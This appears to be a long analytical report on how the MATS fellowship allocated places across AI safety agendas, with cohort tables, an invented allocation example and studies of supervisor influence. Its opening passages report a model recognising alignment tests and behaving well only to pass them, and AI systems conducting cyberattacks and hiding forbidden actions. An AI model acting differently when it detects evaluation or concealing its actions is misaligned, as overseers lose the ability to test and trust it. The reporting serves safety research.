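The team was particularly critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It had mostly judged these tools by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity while using a limited number of parts at once. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what a better score meant for understanding the model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected detectors built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. They still thought the tools were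 good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Their main example of the new approach came from another company. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey identified an internal signal associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The signal that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had made a failing safety test useful again without understanding much of the model's internals. Nanda used the same example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

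Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within about six to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing some basic science.

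Lindsey put more weight than the DeepMind team on the growing need for this work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes could miss more of its thinking. AI systems, including Claude, had also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking", a question interpretability researchers are well placed to study.

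The similar change at Anthropic makes it harder to tell how much Nanda himself influenced what his fellows studied. Some of the new topics hardly existed in 2023, because models did not yet behave in these ways. Another interpretability mentor might have moved in the same direction. The fellows may also have influenced him. At least three of his seven co-authors on the DeepMind statement, Conmy, Chughtai and Josh Engels, were former mentees. Even so, he decided which problems to recommend to applicants and which applicants to accept, so his change of mind reached the fellows quickly.

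Some researchers still pursue full understanding. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. In an older image model, some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributed most of this to flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. In a version with a more modern design, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, where almost none had been easy to interpret before. He also reported that researchers could now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

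Cammarata called this a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still some way from explaining why a model deceived someone. But if he is right, the case for putting more fellows on reverse-engineering is stronger than Nanda's team thought in 2025. Even then, the team said that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, but that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems.

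### The same label for different work

Nanda and his colleagues said their new approach was too broad to count as mechanistic interpretability, and that they did not much care what anyone called the team. DeepMind has kept the team's old name. In an August 2025 call for applications, Nanda still invited people to write a "mech interp paper" with him, though he also said he was pessimistic about the field's original goal.

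The label "interpretability" has lasted partly because it describes the researchers' skills as well as their goal. People who have spent years studying models' internals know how to find and alter signals inside them, and how to test competing explanations of strange behaviour. Nanda's team thought these skills were useful for many safety problems, including some that don't require looking inside the model. A fellow in an interpretability stream could spend three months editing a model's written reasoning to see how its behaviour changes.

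MATS has been slow to update its labels to reflect these changes. In June 2026, two years after Nanda's views began to shift, it listed only "Interpretability" beside his name. By the time it advertised the January 2027 round, it had added "AI Control and Monitoring", although the description of his research was nearly the same.

This matters to anyone using such labels to measure a cohort's agenda mix. Two cohorts could each have eight fellows in Nanda's stream and the same share of interpretability, even if one group reverse-engineered small networks and the other built monitors for deployed models. Conversely, in a cohort of 120, reclassifying his eight fellows from interpretability to control would lower interpretability's share by almost seven percentage points, even if none of them changed projects.

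## Winter 2023–24: how much of the interpretability share came from one large group

MATS admitted 63 fellows from 429 applicants to its fifth cohort, which began in Berkeley in January 2024. Interpretability was easily the largest subject. The fellows presented their projects in ten-minute talks over two days in March, and interpretability filled the first day. Neel Nanda's ten fellows, 16% of the cohort, accounted for part of this, but most of the fellows who studied interpretability had other mentors.

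The number of mentors is less clear. Rocket and colleagues gave a total of 20 at the start of their retrospective but later named 23, of whom seven were returning and 16 were new. MATS's *Winter 2024* page also lists 20. Four of the 23 belonged to New York University's Alignment Research Group, which ran a joint stream. Counting that team as one mentor gives 20, which may explain the lower figure. The average group had 2.7 fellows if there were 23 mentors and 3.2 if there were 20, and Nanda's was more than three times the average either way.

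### Three measures of interpretability

MATS published three figures for interpretability in this cohort, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Talks that featured any kind of interpretability | 52% |
| Talks that featured mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Fellows whose research was on interpretability | 44% |

The two talk figures differ because some fellows studied other kinds of interpretability. The cohort's ten research agendas included concept-based interpretability, for example. MATS cited the 37% figure when it later decided to reduce mechanistic interpretability's share.

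Ryan Kidd gave the share of fellows working on interpretability in the comments on the retrospective. He put evaluations and demonstrations at 18%, oversight and control at 17%, agent foundations at 8% and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) at 3%. With interpretability, these total 90%, which leaves about six fellows working on something else.

Interpretability's share of talks was higher than its share of fellows. This is a little surprising because Nanda's fellows worked in pairs, and if each pair gave one talk, that would have lowered the share of talks. Some talks probably featured interpretability even though the fellow's main subject was something else. For instance, one group working with Stephen Casper disturbed a model's internal activity during training to make its harmful behaviour easier to remove, which could reasonably count as either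 interpretability or robustness work.

The share of fellows is the best of the three for studying how MATS divided its places, because each place funds one person. It is about 28 of the 63. The number is approximate, partly because no whole number of fellows out of 63 rounds to the 18% that Kidd gave for evaluations. MATS may have split some people between categories or used a slightly different total.

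Nanda's own stream shows why he preferred counting fellows to counting mentors: he was 4% of the mentors and had 16% of the fellows.

### How MATS divided the places

Before the cohort began, MATS told potential donors that it had money for about 50 fellows and 23 mentors. It wanted up to seven more mentors, from organisations including Anthropic, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, and 10 to 15 more fellows at $21,000 each. Donations through the funding platform Manifund paid for another 8.5 fellows, at a cost that MATS later calculated as $22,400 each. MATS had also cut the fellows' stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which let it take about 18 more fellows than it could have afforded at the old rate.

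Even so, MATS could not give every mentor as many fellows as they would take. The rule its executives used to ration the places amounts to this:

**the next place goes to the mentor whose next fellow would add the most, among mentors who are still below their maximum**

MATS's retrospective gives no figures for the value of an additional fellow, but a hypothetical example shows how the rule can produce uneven groups. Suppose an experienced mentor's first five fellows would add 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 points of value, and a new mentor's first two would add 6.5 and 4. The first four places go to the experienced mentor, the fifth to the new mentor and the sixth to the experienced mentor. If the experienced mentor will take only four fellows, the sixth place goes to the new mentor instead.

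Under this rule, a mentor gets a large group only if their maximum is high and the value of each additional fellow falls slowly. A slow fall is more likely if the fellows can work largely on their own, as Nanda's could. To give him ten, the executives had to think that his ninth and tenth fellows would add more than another fellow would with any of several other mentors who still had room.

The rule does not directly limit how many places an agenda can get. MATS did consider the balance between agendas when it chose mentors. Rocket and colleagues wrote that a mentor's value depended on who else was doing similar or complementary research, and that they wanted a diverse set of bets. The executives may also have considered this balance when they allocated places, but the published description of that step mentions only the value of another fellow to each mentor.

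MATS did not follow the rule exactly. Most mentors got fewer places than they had asked for and some got their maximum, but two got more. MATS also told donors that it generally kept groups smaller when a mentor was less engaged, unless the applicants seemed particularly self-directed, so some group sizes could still change once the executives had seen who was applying.

### The cohort without Nanda's stream

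If Nanda had not mentored that winter and nobody had filled his places, 18 of the remaining 53 fellows would have worked on interpretability. That is 34%, ten percentage points below the actual share. Interpretability would still have been the largest agenda, well ahead of evaluations and oversight, which had about 11 fellows each.

Removing Nanda's whole stream is a rather extreme test, since any mentor would have had some fellows. If the stream had had three fellows, roughly the average, 21 of 56 fellows would have worked on interpretability, or about 38%.

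Both calculations assume that the places disappear. If MATS had instead refilled *r* of Nanda's ten places, and *a* of those had gone to interpretability, the result would be:

**interpretability's share = (18 + *a*) ÷ (53 + *r*)**

| What happens to the places | Interpretability fellows | All fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cohort | 28 | 63 | 44% |
| Nanda has no fellows; nobody fills his places | 18 | 53 | 34% |
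| Nanda has three fellows; nobody fills the other seven places | 21 | 56 | 38% |
| Other interpretability mentors take all ten places | 28 | 63 | 44% |
| Mentors in other agendas take all ten places | 18 | 63 | 29% |
| Nanda has three fellows; other agendas take the other seven places | 21 | 63 | 33% |

If the cohort had stayed at 63 without Nanda's stream, interpretability's share would have been between 29% and 44%. The stream therefore accounts for at most 16 percentage points of interpretability's actual share, and possibly none.

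The cases in which somebody fills the places are more realistic, because most mentors had room for more fellows and MATS had been trying to raise money for seven additional mentors. There were also enough good applicants, since Rocket and colleagues considered the people they had narrowly rejected generally quite talented. MATS might have had a little less to spend without Nanda, because funders' enthusiasm for the mentors affected its budget, but it would probably have spent most of the money on other streams.

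It is much harder to say which streams would have received the ten places. If they had gone to the remaining agendas in proportion to their size, interpretability's share would again have been 34%. A better estimate would require knowing the maximum number of fellows each mentor could take and which mentor the executives thought should get the next one.

The calculation also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way if Nanda had not been available. Some of his ten fellows might have found another interpretability mentor. One mentor in the cohort believed that at least one of their own fellows had received an offer from another mentor. If any of the 20 trainees Nanda turned down joined other interpretability streams, they are among the 18 fellows counted as independent of him.

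### The other interpretability mentors

In the comments on the retrospective, a mentor from the following round estimated that about eight of the 23 mentors had worked on mechanistic interpretability. If that is right, it is possible to separate the effect of having many interpretability mentors from the effect of one mentor having a large group.

| | Interpretability mentors | Share of mentors | Fellows per interpretability mentor | Ratio to cohort average | Share of fellows |
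|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Nanda | 8 of 23 | 35% | 3.5 | 1.28 | 44% |
| Without Nanda | 7 of 22 | 32% | 2.6 | 1.07 | 34% |

The other seven interpretability mentors had groups of about the usual size. Eight mentors with average groups would have had about 22 fellows, or 35% of the cohort. Most of interpretability's share therefore came from the number of mentors, and Nanda's unusually large group accounts for nearly all of the other nine percentage points.

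This split is rough because the estimate of eight covers only mechanistic interpretability, while the 28 fellows include some who worked on other kinds. If ten mentors worked on interpretability in the broader sense, they were already 43% of all mentors. The nine besides Nanda would then have averaged only two fellows each, and his large group would have made up for their small ones.

A comparison with the previous summer also suggests that other mentors mattered a lot. According to the winter call for applications, nine people had gone on from Nanda's training phase to the main programme in the previous round, so his stream grew by only one fellow in winter. Yet mechanistic interpretability went from about a fifth of projects to 37% of talks. If these shares roughly matched the shares of fellows, the number of people studying it rose from about 12 to about 23, and Nanda's stream accounted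 for only one of the 11 additional people.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the 16 new mentors, was part of the reason. About nine of the 19 papers that MATS features on its page for the cohort are on interpretability. Nanda co-wrote two of them and Garriga-Alonso three. Nanda's two were about new ways to break a model's workings into parts that people could understand. Garriga-Alonso's fellows spent some of their time checking whether methods like these could be trusted. Niels uit de Bos tested three published "circuits", the parts of a network that researchers believed were responsible for particular tasks, by looking for cases in which each behaved differently from the full model. Two failed even on ordinary examples of their task. In another project, fellows built small networks with known circuits, so that researchers could test whether their methods found the right ones.

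Lee Sharkey also co-wrote one of the interpretability papers. The list shows that a good deal of interpretability research was going on outside Nanda's stream, but it is not a reliable count of who did what that winter. Victoria Krakovna, who was not among the 23 mentors, co-wrote two of the papers on it.

### Three mentors who dropped off the list

Interpretability's share also depended on who did not mentor. When MATS opened applications in October 2023, its list of mentors included Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, who were not among the final 23. None of them was mainly an interpretability researcher.

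All three had also signed up to mentor in the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, was running for about 20 people that winter. They may have decided that one programme was enough. Evan Hubinger was on both lists too, but did mentor for MATS.

If the three mentors had stayed, with average-sized groups and no fellows working on interpretability, they would have supervised about eight people. Interpretability's share of the cohort would then have been about 39%, whether MATS had funded eight extra places (making it 28 of 71 fellows) or taken them from all the other streams in proportion to their size. Losing three average-sized streams in other agendas could therefore have raised interpretability's share by about five points. That is nearly as much as the increase from giving Nanda ten fellows instead of three, assuming the other seven places would otherwise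 not have been in the cohort.

### Did applicants want interpretability anyway?

The cohort may have had so much interpretability because that was what people wanted to study. When someone asked about the number of interpretability mentors in the next round, MATS replied that interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and potential mentors. It based this on a chart of the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the next two programmes, in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25.

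Among everyone who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25, MATS counted 24 people in interpretability, more than in oversight and control (18) or evaluations (14), but only about 28% of the total. This makes it more likely that interpretability would have been the largest agenda in winter 2023–24 without Nanda, but it does not explain why the share was as high as 44%. The supply of mentors may also have been different in the earlier round.

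Applicants' preferences probably had little direct effect on the mix, because there were almost seven applicants for every fellow, and even the least selective mentor turned down two-thirds of their applicants. If every stream has more suitable applicants than places, the number of places determines how many fellows it gets. Popularity could still matter indirectly if MATS recruited more mentors in subjects that applicants liked.

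The mix of interests among applicants also depends on who is mentoring. Candidates for the winter 2023–24 cohort had to apply to a named mentor, and none of the mentors worked on governance. In the comments below Constellation's announcement, Kidd told people mainly interested in governance that Astra was "an obviously better choice" for them, because it had governance mentors and MATS did not. Anyone who took this sensible advice and skipped MATS was missing from its applicant pool, so a later look at that pool would have understated interest in governance.

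The chart of 1,331 applicants could have the same problem. MATS had already published a list of mentors for summer 2024 when it reported 1,220 applicants for that round. Some people would have applied because they saw a mentor they wanted to work with, and others would have stayed away because they saw nobody suitable.

Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, made a broader version of this argument in the discussion of the retrospective. He argued that MATS could not treat the cohort's interests as a given, because it chose the mentors and strongly influenced which fellows got in. He thought the selection process gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. Kidd partly agreed, noting that fellows generally wanted to continue with their current agenda, which might be unsurprising after they had competed so hard for a place working on it.

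But some of the demand for interpretability came from outside MATS. Before a careers fair that winter, 23 fellows said which employers they would most like to meet, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Nanda thought this was reasonable for the many fellows who did interpretability, because those companies had some of the main teams in the field. Akash suspected that people also took up subjects because they wanted to work at companies that were hiring for them. Someone with that motive would have been drawn to interpretability whoever was mentoring at MATS. To find out how many applicants were like this, MATS would have to ask them what they wanted to study before they saw the list of mentors.

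## Two ways to divide places: by mentor supply or by research priority

By the time MATS published its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort in spring 2024, its organisers thought the cohort had included too much mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues gave reasons for building a programme around the mentors who volunteer and reasons for steering it, and several readers debated the question in the comments. Hardly anyone wanted to divide places purely by mentor supply or purely by research priority. The hard case was an agenda that looked important but had few good people offering to mentor.

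### Why follow the mentors?

MATS's view that mentors are the best judges of applicants has some merit, since an outsider would struggle to mark Dalrymple's question about stochastic hybrid systems. But mentors can misjudge applicants too. That winter, MATS paid a company to test some applicants' programming. One mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, and later said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

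This argument is about who should fill a place, and organisers can let mentors choose their fellows under either rule. It favours supply-driven allocation only if dividing places by research priority would force organisers to fill a fixed number of places on an agenda with people its mentors don't want.

The scarcity of supervision is a better reason. When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, 95% said it would take away from their own projects. MATS also asked what they would have done that winter if they had not mentored at all. For 74%, mentoring had taken time from the projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for during the programme. Some mentors would have mentored for another programme instead.

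Each place therefore takes some of the mentor's research time, as well as money for the fellow's stipend and housing. If organisers persuade a governance researcher to take two more fellows than planned, the researcher may do less of the governance research the organisers wanted to encourage. Mentors presumably allow for this when they state a maximum, and supply-driven allocation stays within that maximum.

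The survey does not show how much time mentors would lose. The 95% would include both a mentor who would lose an hour a week and one who would lose a day a week. The survey also leaves out what the extra fellow would contribute to the mentor's research, which may be less than mentors hope. Many fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues thought this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks.

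There is also a case for putting good teaching ahead of the best topic. A fellow who spends three months with an excellent researcher on a less important problem may learn how to choose experiments and when to give up on an idea, and can use those skills elsewhere. The same fellow may learn and produce little under a poor supervisor, even on an important problem.

Fellows' own ratings suggest that much of what they gained would be useful on another agenda. On ten-point scales, they thought their technical skill in their own research area had improved by 1.53 points on average, their knowledge of other organisations' agendas by 1.93 and their ability to steer a project by 1.35.

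Some fellows got much less from their mentors than others. One said that in the last few weeks they had only one 20-to-30-minute meeting a week and almost no help over Slack. Another said their mentor knew the project only in outline, which was great for intellectual freedom, but they would have liked more involvement. Still, only 38% of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, so a place with a weak mentor is not necessarily wasted.

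### Why set priorities?

Volunteers decide separately whether to mentor, mostly without knowing who else will. But as Rocket and colleagues pointed out, what each mentor adds depends on who else is chosen. A ninth interpretability mentor may supervise projects much like those of the other eight, while the first mentor in a neglected area brings in something new. But a second control researcher might make the first more useful, if one group builds monitors and the other tries to get past them. The organisers can see the whole list of mentors and take these effects into account.

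Another consideration was whether a mentor already had a good supply of recruits. If a university or employer sends a researcher plenty of capable students, MATS adds less by sending a few more. A researcher who is short of applicants may gain more from the programme even if their agenda is no better.

The programme is also large enough to influence the field whichever way it divides places. Sixty fellows are equivalent to 12% of a field of 500 technical researchers, and the 28 who worked on interpretability in winter 2023–24 are equivalent to almost 6%. Rocket and colleagues worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field. The real effect of a cohort is smaller than these percentages, because some fellows leave or change topic and others would have joined the field anyway. But if the organisers divide places by mentor supply, they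 will tend to strengthen the agendas that already have the most senior researchers.

However, MATS took what Rocket and colleagues called a "greedy" approach, a computing term for taking the best immediate step each time. The organisers focused on the next programme and were unlikely to save much money for a later one if they could fund another good fellow now. This makes sense when there are more strong applicants than places. It works less well for an agenda with hardly any mentors, where the first few rounds may achieve little and the main benefit comes when former fellows start to supervise others, as some of Nanda's did.

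### Akash's objection and the replies

Akash argued that MATS had helped shape what its fellows wanted to study. He called for many more mentors in governance and technical governance, though he said his own job in AI policy might make him a bit biased. He thought it was harder to argue that AI companies were short of talent, because they were already very popular employers and could pay more than governments.

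Nanda, who declared his bias as a DeepMind employee, defended the fellows who hoped to join AI companies' safety teams. He thought it extremely important that whoever builds human-level AI has a world-class alignment team. Some research needs direct access to the most advanced models, and he expected people early in their careers to learn technical skills faster on those teams. Akash agreed with a lot of this, but he was asking why MATS had put together such a cohort, which Nanda had taken as given.

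Kidd thought a shortage of mentors was holding MATS back in governance, and that it was not passing up good opportunities there. Before the next two rounds, MATS had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to spread the word, which brought in seven more expressions of interest. Money was not the obstacle that summer. He said that if ERA, another AI safety fellowship, disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors.

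Kidd also wondered what the extra governance fellows would do afterwards. He asked, but did not answer, whether there were enough jobs to justify governance as the main career plan for someone already good at machine learning, and whether employers wanted newcomers with a technical background or experienced policy researchers from other fields. Organisers would need at least rough answers before setting a target, since an important agenda can still have few openings for beginners.

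Akash was pleased with the outreach and accepted that governance mentors might be harder to find. He was right that MATS had helped shape its fellows' preferences, but judging by Kidd's figures, it probably could not have changed its mix quickly. With groups of average size, seven new mentors would have supervised about 20 fellows, or a sixth of the places in two cohorts of 60, and MATS might not have wanted all seven.

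Another commenter questioned how far MATS should rely on mentors' judgement. Kidd had cited mentors' ratings of their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk, which had a median of eight out of ten. The commenter pointed out that many of these mentors worked at AI companies, or closely with them, and doubted that they could judge whether working there was good for the world. The same doubt applies to the choice of agendas, because a mentor who judges a fellow's research well may still misjudge whether their own employer's favourite agenda deserves another place.

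### ERA's governance fellows

Akash's example of a programme with different priorities was ERA. He wrote that two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance in 2024. He gave no source, but the following year's cohort makes the figure plausible. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists 30 people, of whom 12 were in governance, nine in technical governance and nine in technical safety. The two governance tracks made up 70% of the cohort.

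MATS might have classified some of ERA's technical governance fellows differently. One built a benchmark for breaches of US housing law, one tested whether advanced models could help with influence operations, and one studied self-preservation in a model. If these three counted as evaluations or other technical work, ERA's governance share would be 60%, still far above any share MATS had reached by then.

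So a fellowship could fill around 20 governance places in one summer. ERA may not have done it by setting priorities first, because a programme whose organisers know many governance researchers could end up with the same cohort by following mentor supply. MATS might not have been able to do the same. Kidd counted ERA among the programmes already making good use of the available governance mentors, so ERA's success may be part of the reason MATS found so few.

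### An invented example with ten places

Suppose a programme has ten places to divide between two agendas, A and B. The first fellow on A adds 1 unit of value, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. B is twice as important, so its fellows add 2, then 1, then 2/3. If *a* fellows work on A and *b* on B, and all of them have good mentors, then:

**total value = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) + 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*b*), where *a* + *b* = 10**

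A's mentors offer 12 places, and B's good mentors offer three. Dividing the ten places in proportion to these offers gives eight to A and two to B, for a total value of 5.72.

The organisers can find the best division by awarding places one at a time, each to the agenda whose next fellow would add more. If B had unlimited good mentors, it would get seven places and A three, because B's seventh fellow would add 2/7, or about 0.29, while A's fourth would add 0.25.

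But B has only three places with good mentors. If any further B mentors are half as effective, a fellow with one of them adds half as much. Each B fellow from the fourth on then adds exactly as much as the same-numbered fellow in A, and the best division is five each. If the further mentors are only a quarter as effective, B's fourth fellow adds 0.125, less than the 0.143 that A's seventh adds, so A should have seven places and B only three.

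| Further B mentors | Best division (A and B) | Total value | Value if organisers insist on 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first | 3 and 7 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Half as effective | 5 and 5 | 6.40 | 6.26 |
| A quarter as effective | 7 and 3 | 6.26 | 5.88 |

B is equally important in every row, so the answer changes only with the quality of the next available mentor. In this example, using even one more B mentor is worthwhile only if that mentor is more than 2/7 (about 29%) as effective as the first ones.

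A proportional division does badly in all three cases, partly because it leaves one of B's good places empty. Even an inflexible target of three and seven does slightly better than the proportional division when the extra mentors are a quarter as effective. The target would do worse if they were less than about 14% as effective, or if the organisers were wrong about B. If B's fellows were really worth half as much as A's, and all the mentors were good, the target would produce 3.13 units and the proportional division 3.47.

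The rule that MATS described for winter 2023–24 works in the same way, so it would produce the best division in every row, but only if the executives counted the agenda's importance as part of a fellow's value and knew how good the next mentor was. They often know least about that mentor, because they probably ask the best-known researchers on a neglected agenda first. They could find out by giving a new mentor one or two fellows and seeing how it goes, which would use fairly few places.

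### Do students keep their supervisors' topics?

The example leaves out what fellows do after the programme. If most of them stay on their mentor's agenda, one cohort's mix of topics affects the field for years, and organisers have more reason to set priorities. If fellows change topics easily, good teaching matters more. Nanda said in his experience fellows often stay in the same field, but not always. Researchers have studied the question on a much larger scale among doctoral students.

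Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, studied 46,774 people who completed science and technology doctorates in France between 1995 and 2013. They used a neural network to compare the summary of each thesis with those of the papers its supervisor published during the doctorate, and recorded the closest match. Most theses were close to at least one of the supervisor's papers, but a long tail were not.

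A low score does not always mean the student was independent. In one example, a student's thesis hardly resembled the supervisor's work but closely matched a co-supervisor's. Using the closest match also gives supervisors with many papers more chances to look similar, which may partly explain why students of productive supervisors seemed less independent.

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens after the thesis, using more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It groups each pair's papers into topics according to which papers other researchers cited together, then calculates what share of the mentee's topics were new, meaning that the mentor had never published on them.

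Among mentees with careers longer than 30 years, working only on new topics was the rarest pattern. Most who moved away from their mentors' topics did so gradually. In the first ten years, mentees' work on new topics had less citation impact than their work on their mentors' main or secondary topics. New topics overtook the main ones only after about 20 years. Mentees whose topics had moved a moderate distance from their mentors' had the most impact overall.

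Xing and colleagues could not tell whether a mentee had inherited a shared topic from the mentor. Anything the two wrote together counts as shared, and the mentor may sometimes have followed the mentee. Students also choose supervisors whose subjects they already like. *Diversifying history*, an analysis of US history dissertations, shows that these pairings can be far from random. In the 1990s, 63% of the students of women advisers were women, compared with 35% of the students of men, and the choice of dissertation topic was correlated with the pairing. So some of the resemblance between students and supervisors probably existed before they met.

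People who leave research make the figures harder to interpret. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that life sciences trainees whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to train researchers themselves. If so, a study of people with long careers will overstate how many students keep their mentors' topics. But Patsali and colleagues found the opposite in France, where a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with a 2.1-percentage-point lower chance of getting an academic post within five years.

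Supervisors may pass on habits as well as topics. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly 87,840 scientists moved into new fields as they published more. The scientists' pace tended to resemble their advisers', though slightly less for students who came later in an adviser's career. This is a correlation too, but it suggests that a fellow could leave a mentor's subject and still take up problems in much the same way.

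### Evidence from shorter placements

The best comparison group comes from a research placement for doctors. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could do their military service by spending two to three years at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so many applied who would not otherwise have considered research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied 3,075 applicants from 1965 to 1975, comparing those who attended with similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place.

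The doctors who attended were more likely to enter academic medicine and less likely to leave later for purely clinical work. According to a later version of *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, they were twice as likely to choose a research-focused position after training. They also kept a preference for "translational" research, which connects laboratory findings with patient treatment. But the NIH decided whom to admit, and may have picked people who were more promising in ways the data do not capture. The doctors also picked up the general style of a whole institution, which is different from keeping one supervisor's topic.

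A Swiss university came closer to a random experiment, though with much younger students. First-year students had to write a research paper in business, economics or law, and because too many wanted business, the university assigned subjects in a way unrelated to the students' characteristics. According to *Does Exposure to Economics Bring New Majors to the Field?*, writing in economics raised a student's chance of majoring in it by 2.7 percentage points. This was a sizeable increase for a subject that only about 15% of students majored in, but the assignment changed very few students' decisions.

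AI safety fellows fall between these groups. Their main programme lasts about three months, much less than a doctorate or an NIH placement, and many arrive with a degree or a job in another subject that they could return to. For both reasons, a mentor probably has less influence on their later topics than a doctoral supervisor has on a student's.

But mentors' influence on fellows' work could outlast the programme. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 50 fellows applied for an extension and 36 had been accepted by the time of the retrospective, so more than half of the cohort could spend several more months on their projects. At the end of the programme, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle, and a fellow with one interpretability paper can probably publish a second more easily than a first paper in governance. Kidd noted that MATS lets senior researchers on companies'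 safety teams work with fellows for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them. Fellows whose mentors hire them will probably keep working on something close to the mentor's agenda.

None of these studies gives a number that organisers could apply directly to a fellowship, and the plausible effects vary widely. If a third of 60 fellows ended up on an agenda they would not otherwise have chosen, that would be 20 people, or 4% of a field of 500, and organisers should think hard about which agendas the field needs. If the effect were as small as in the Swiss study, it would be about two people, and organisers could mostly look for the best teachers.

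MATS could get a better estimate by copying the NIH comparison. In summer 2026, 63 applicants whom mentors considered good enough to rank got no offer. In a few years, MATS could compare what they are working on with what the fellows in the same streams are working on.

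## Mid-2024 to 2025: how MATS changed its choice of mentors

In spring 2024 MATS decided to take fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors. The subject had featured in 37% of the talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 cohort, and Rocket and colleagues thought it was over-represented. For summer 2024 MATS planned to favour evaluations, scalable oversight and control when choosing mentors and allocating places. It also planned to take on governance mentors and set up a board of senior researchers to advise on who should mentor.

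MATS had specific shares of fellows in mind for the summer:

| Agenda | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |

Under the plan, oversight and control would gain about as much as interpretability lost. Evaluations would not grow, although Rocket and colleagues had said they should. The plan depended on which mentors were available as well as on MATS's priorities, so MATS may not have found enough people to supervise evaluations.

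The change was also smaller than it looks, because the cohort was growing. MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors that summer. If it met its 35% target exactly, about 32 fellows worked on interpretability, up from 28 the previous winter. One of the summer mentors counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39, or 28%. The share had been roughly 35% in winter, but the mentor thought the real difference might not be large.

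It is unclear whether MATS met the target, because its page for the summer 2024 cohort does not break down the fellows by agenda. The figures for the following winter show a much larger fall, to 23%, after MATS had changed how it chose mentors.

### The first governance mentors

MATS finally found governance mentors in 2024. Rocket and colleagues had promised at least two in technical governance for the summer, as a trial to help MATS decide whether to continue with the subject. A few days later the list had grown to four, or six counting two people who worked mainly on value alignment. MATS had approached 25 researchers about this cohort and the next, and heard from seven more.

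Ryan Kidd said MATS was considering a larger move into governance, but "available mentors are clearly a limiting constraint". He said MATS would expand governance in the winter if more good candidates came forward in the next month or two. He was also looking for partnerships with policy organisations, and considering a different kind of programme for researchers who did not want to be connected with the rationalist and longtermist communities.

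The four governance mentors made up 10% of the summer's total. If their groups were average in size, they had about nine fellows between them. That is a small share, but in earlier cohorts no governance mentor had taken any fellows into the main research phase.

### Choosing among 87 volunteers

Kidd had picked the mentors for summer 2022 largely from people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the same office. In 2026 he told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that this had come to seem a very arbitrary way to influence the field's future, especially once MATS had funding for 60 fellows. He worried that the agendas MATS emphasised early on could have lasting effects. He wanted to combine the opinions of many people, but only those who had thought about AI safety for a long time.

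By winter 2024–25 MATS also had far more prospective mentors than it could use. The 87 who applied expected to take about 223 fellows in total, or 2.6 each, but MATS planned to accept 80 fellows. In summer 2023 it had turned away only about two prospective mentors.

To find advisers, MATS listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. They came from AI companies, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on interpretability, six on control or red-teaming, five on evaluations, four on governance and only one on agent foundations. Most worked in more than one field.

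The advisers concentrated on applicants in fields they knew. They rated each one from 1 to 10, said how confident they were, and suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. The median applicant had four reviewers. Only one, who applied late, had fewer than three.

MATS then used the average ratings as follows:

- It generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more.
- It accepted some of those between 5 and 7, choosing people who would make the cohort's research more varied.
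- In certain neglected areas, it gave particular attention to the ratings of advisers who specialised in them.

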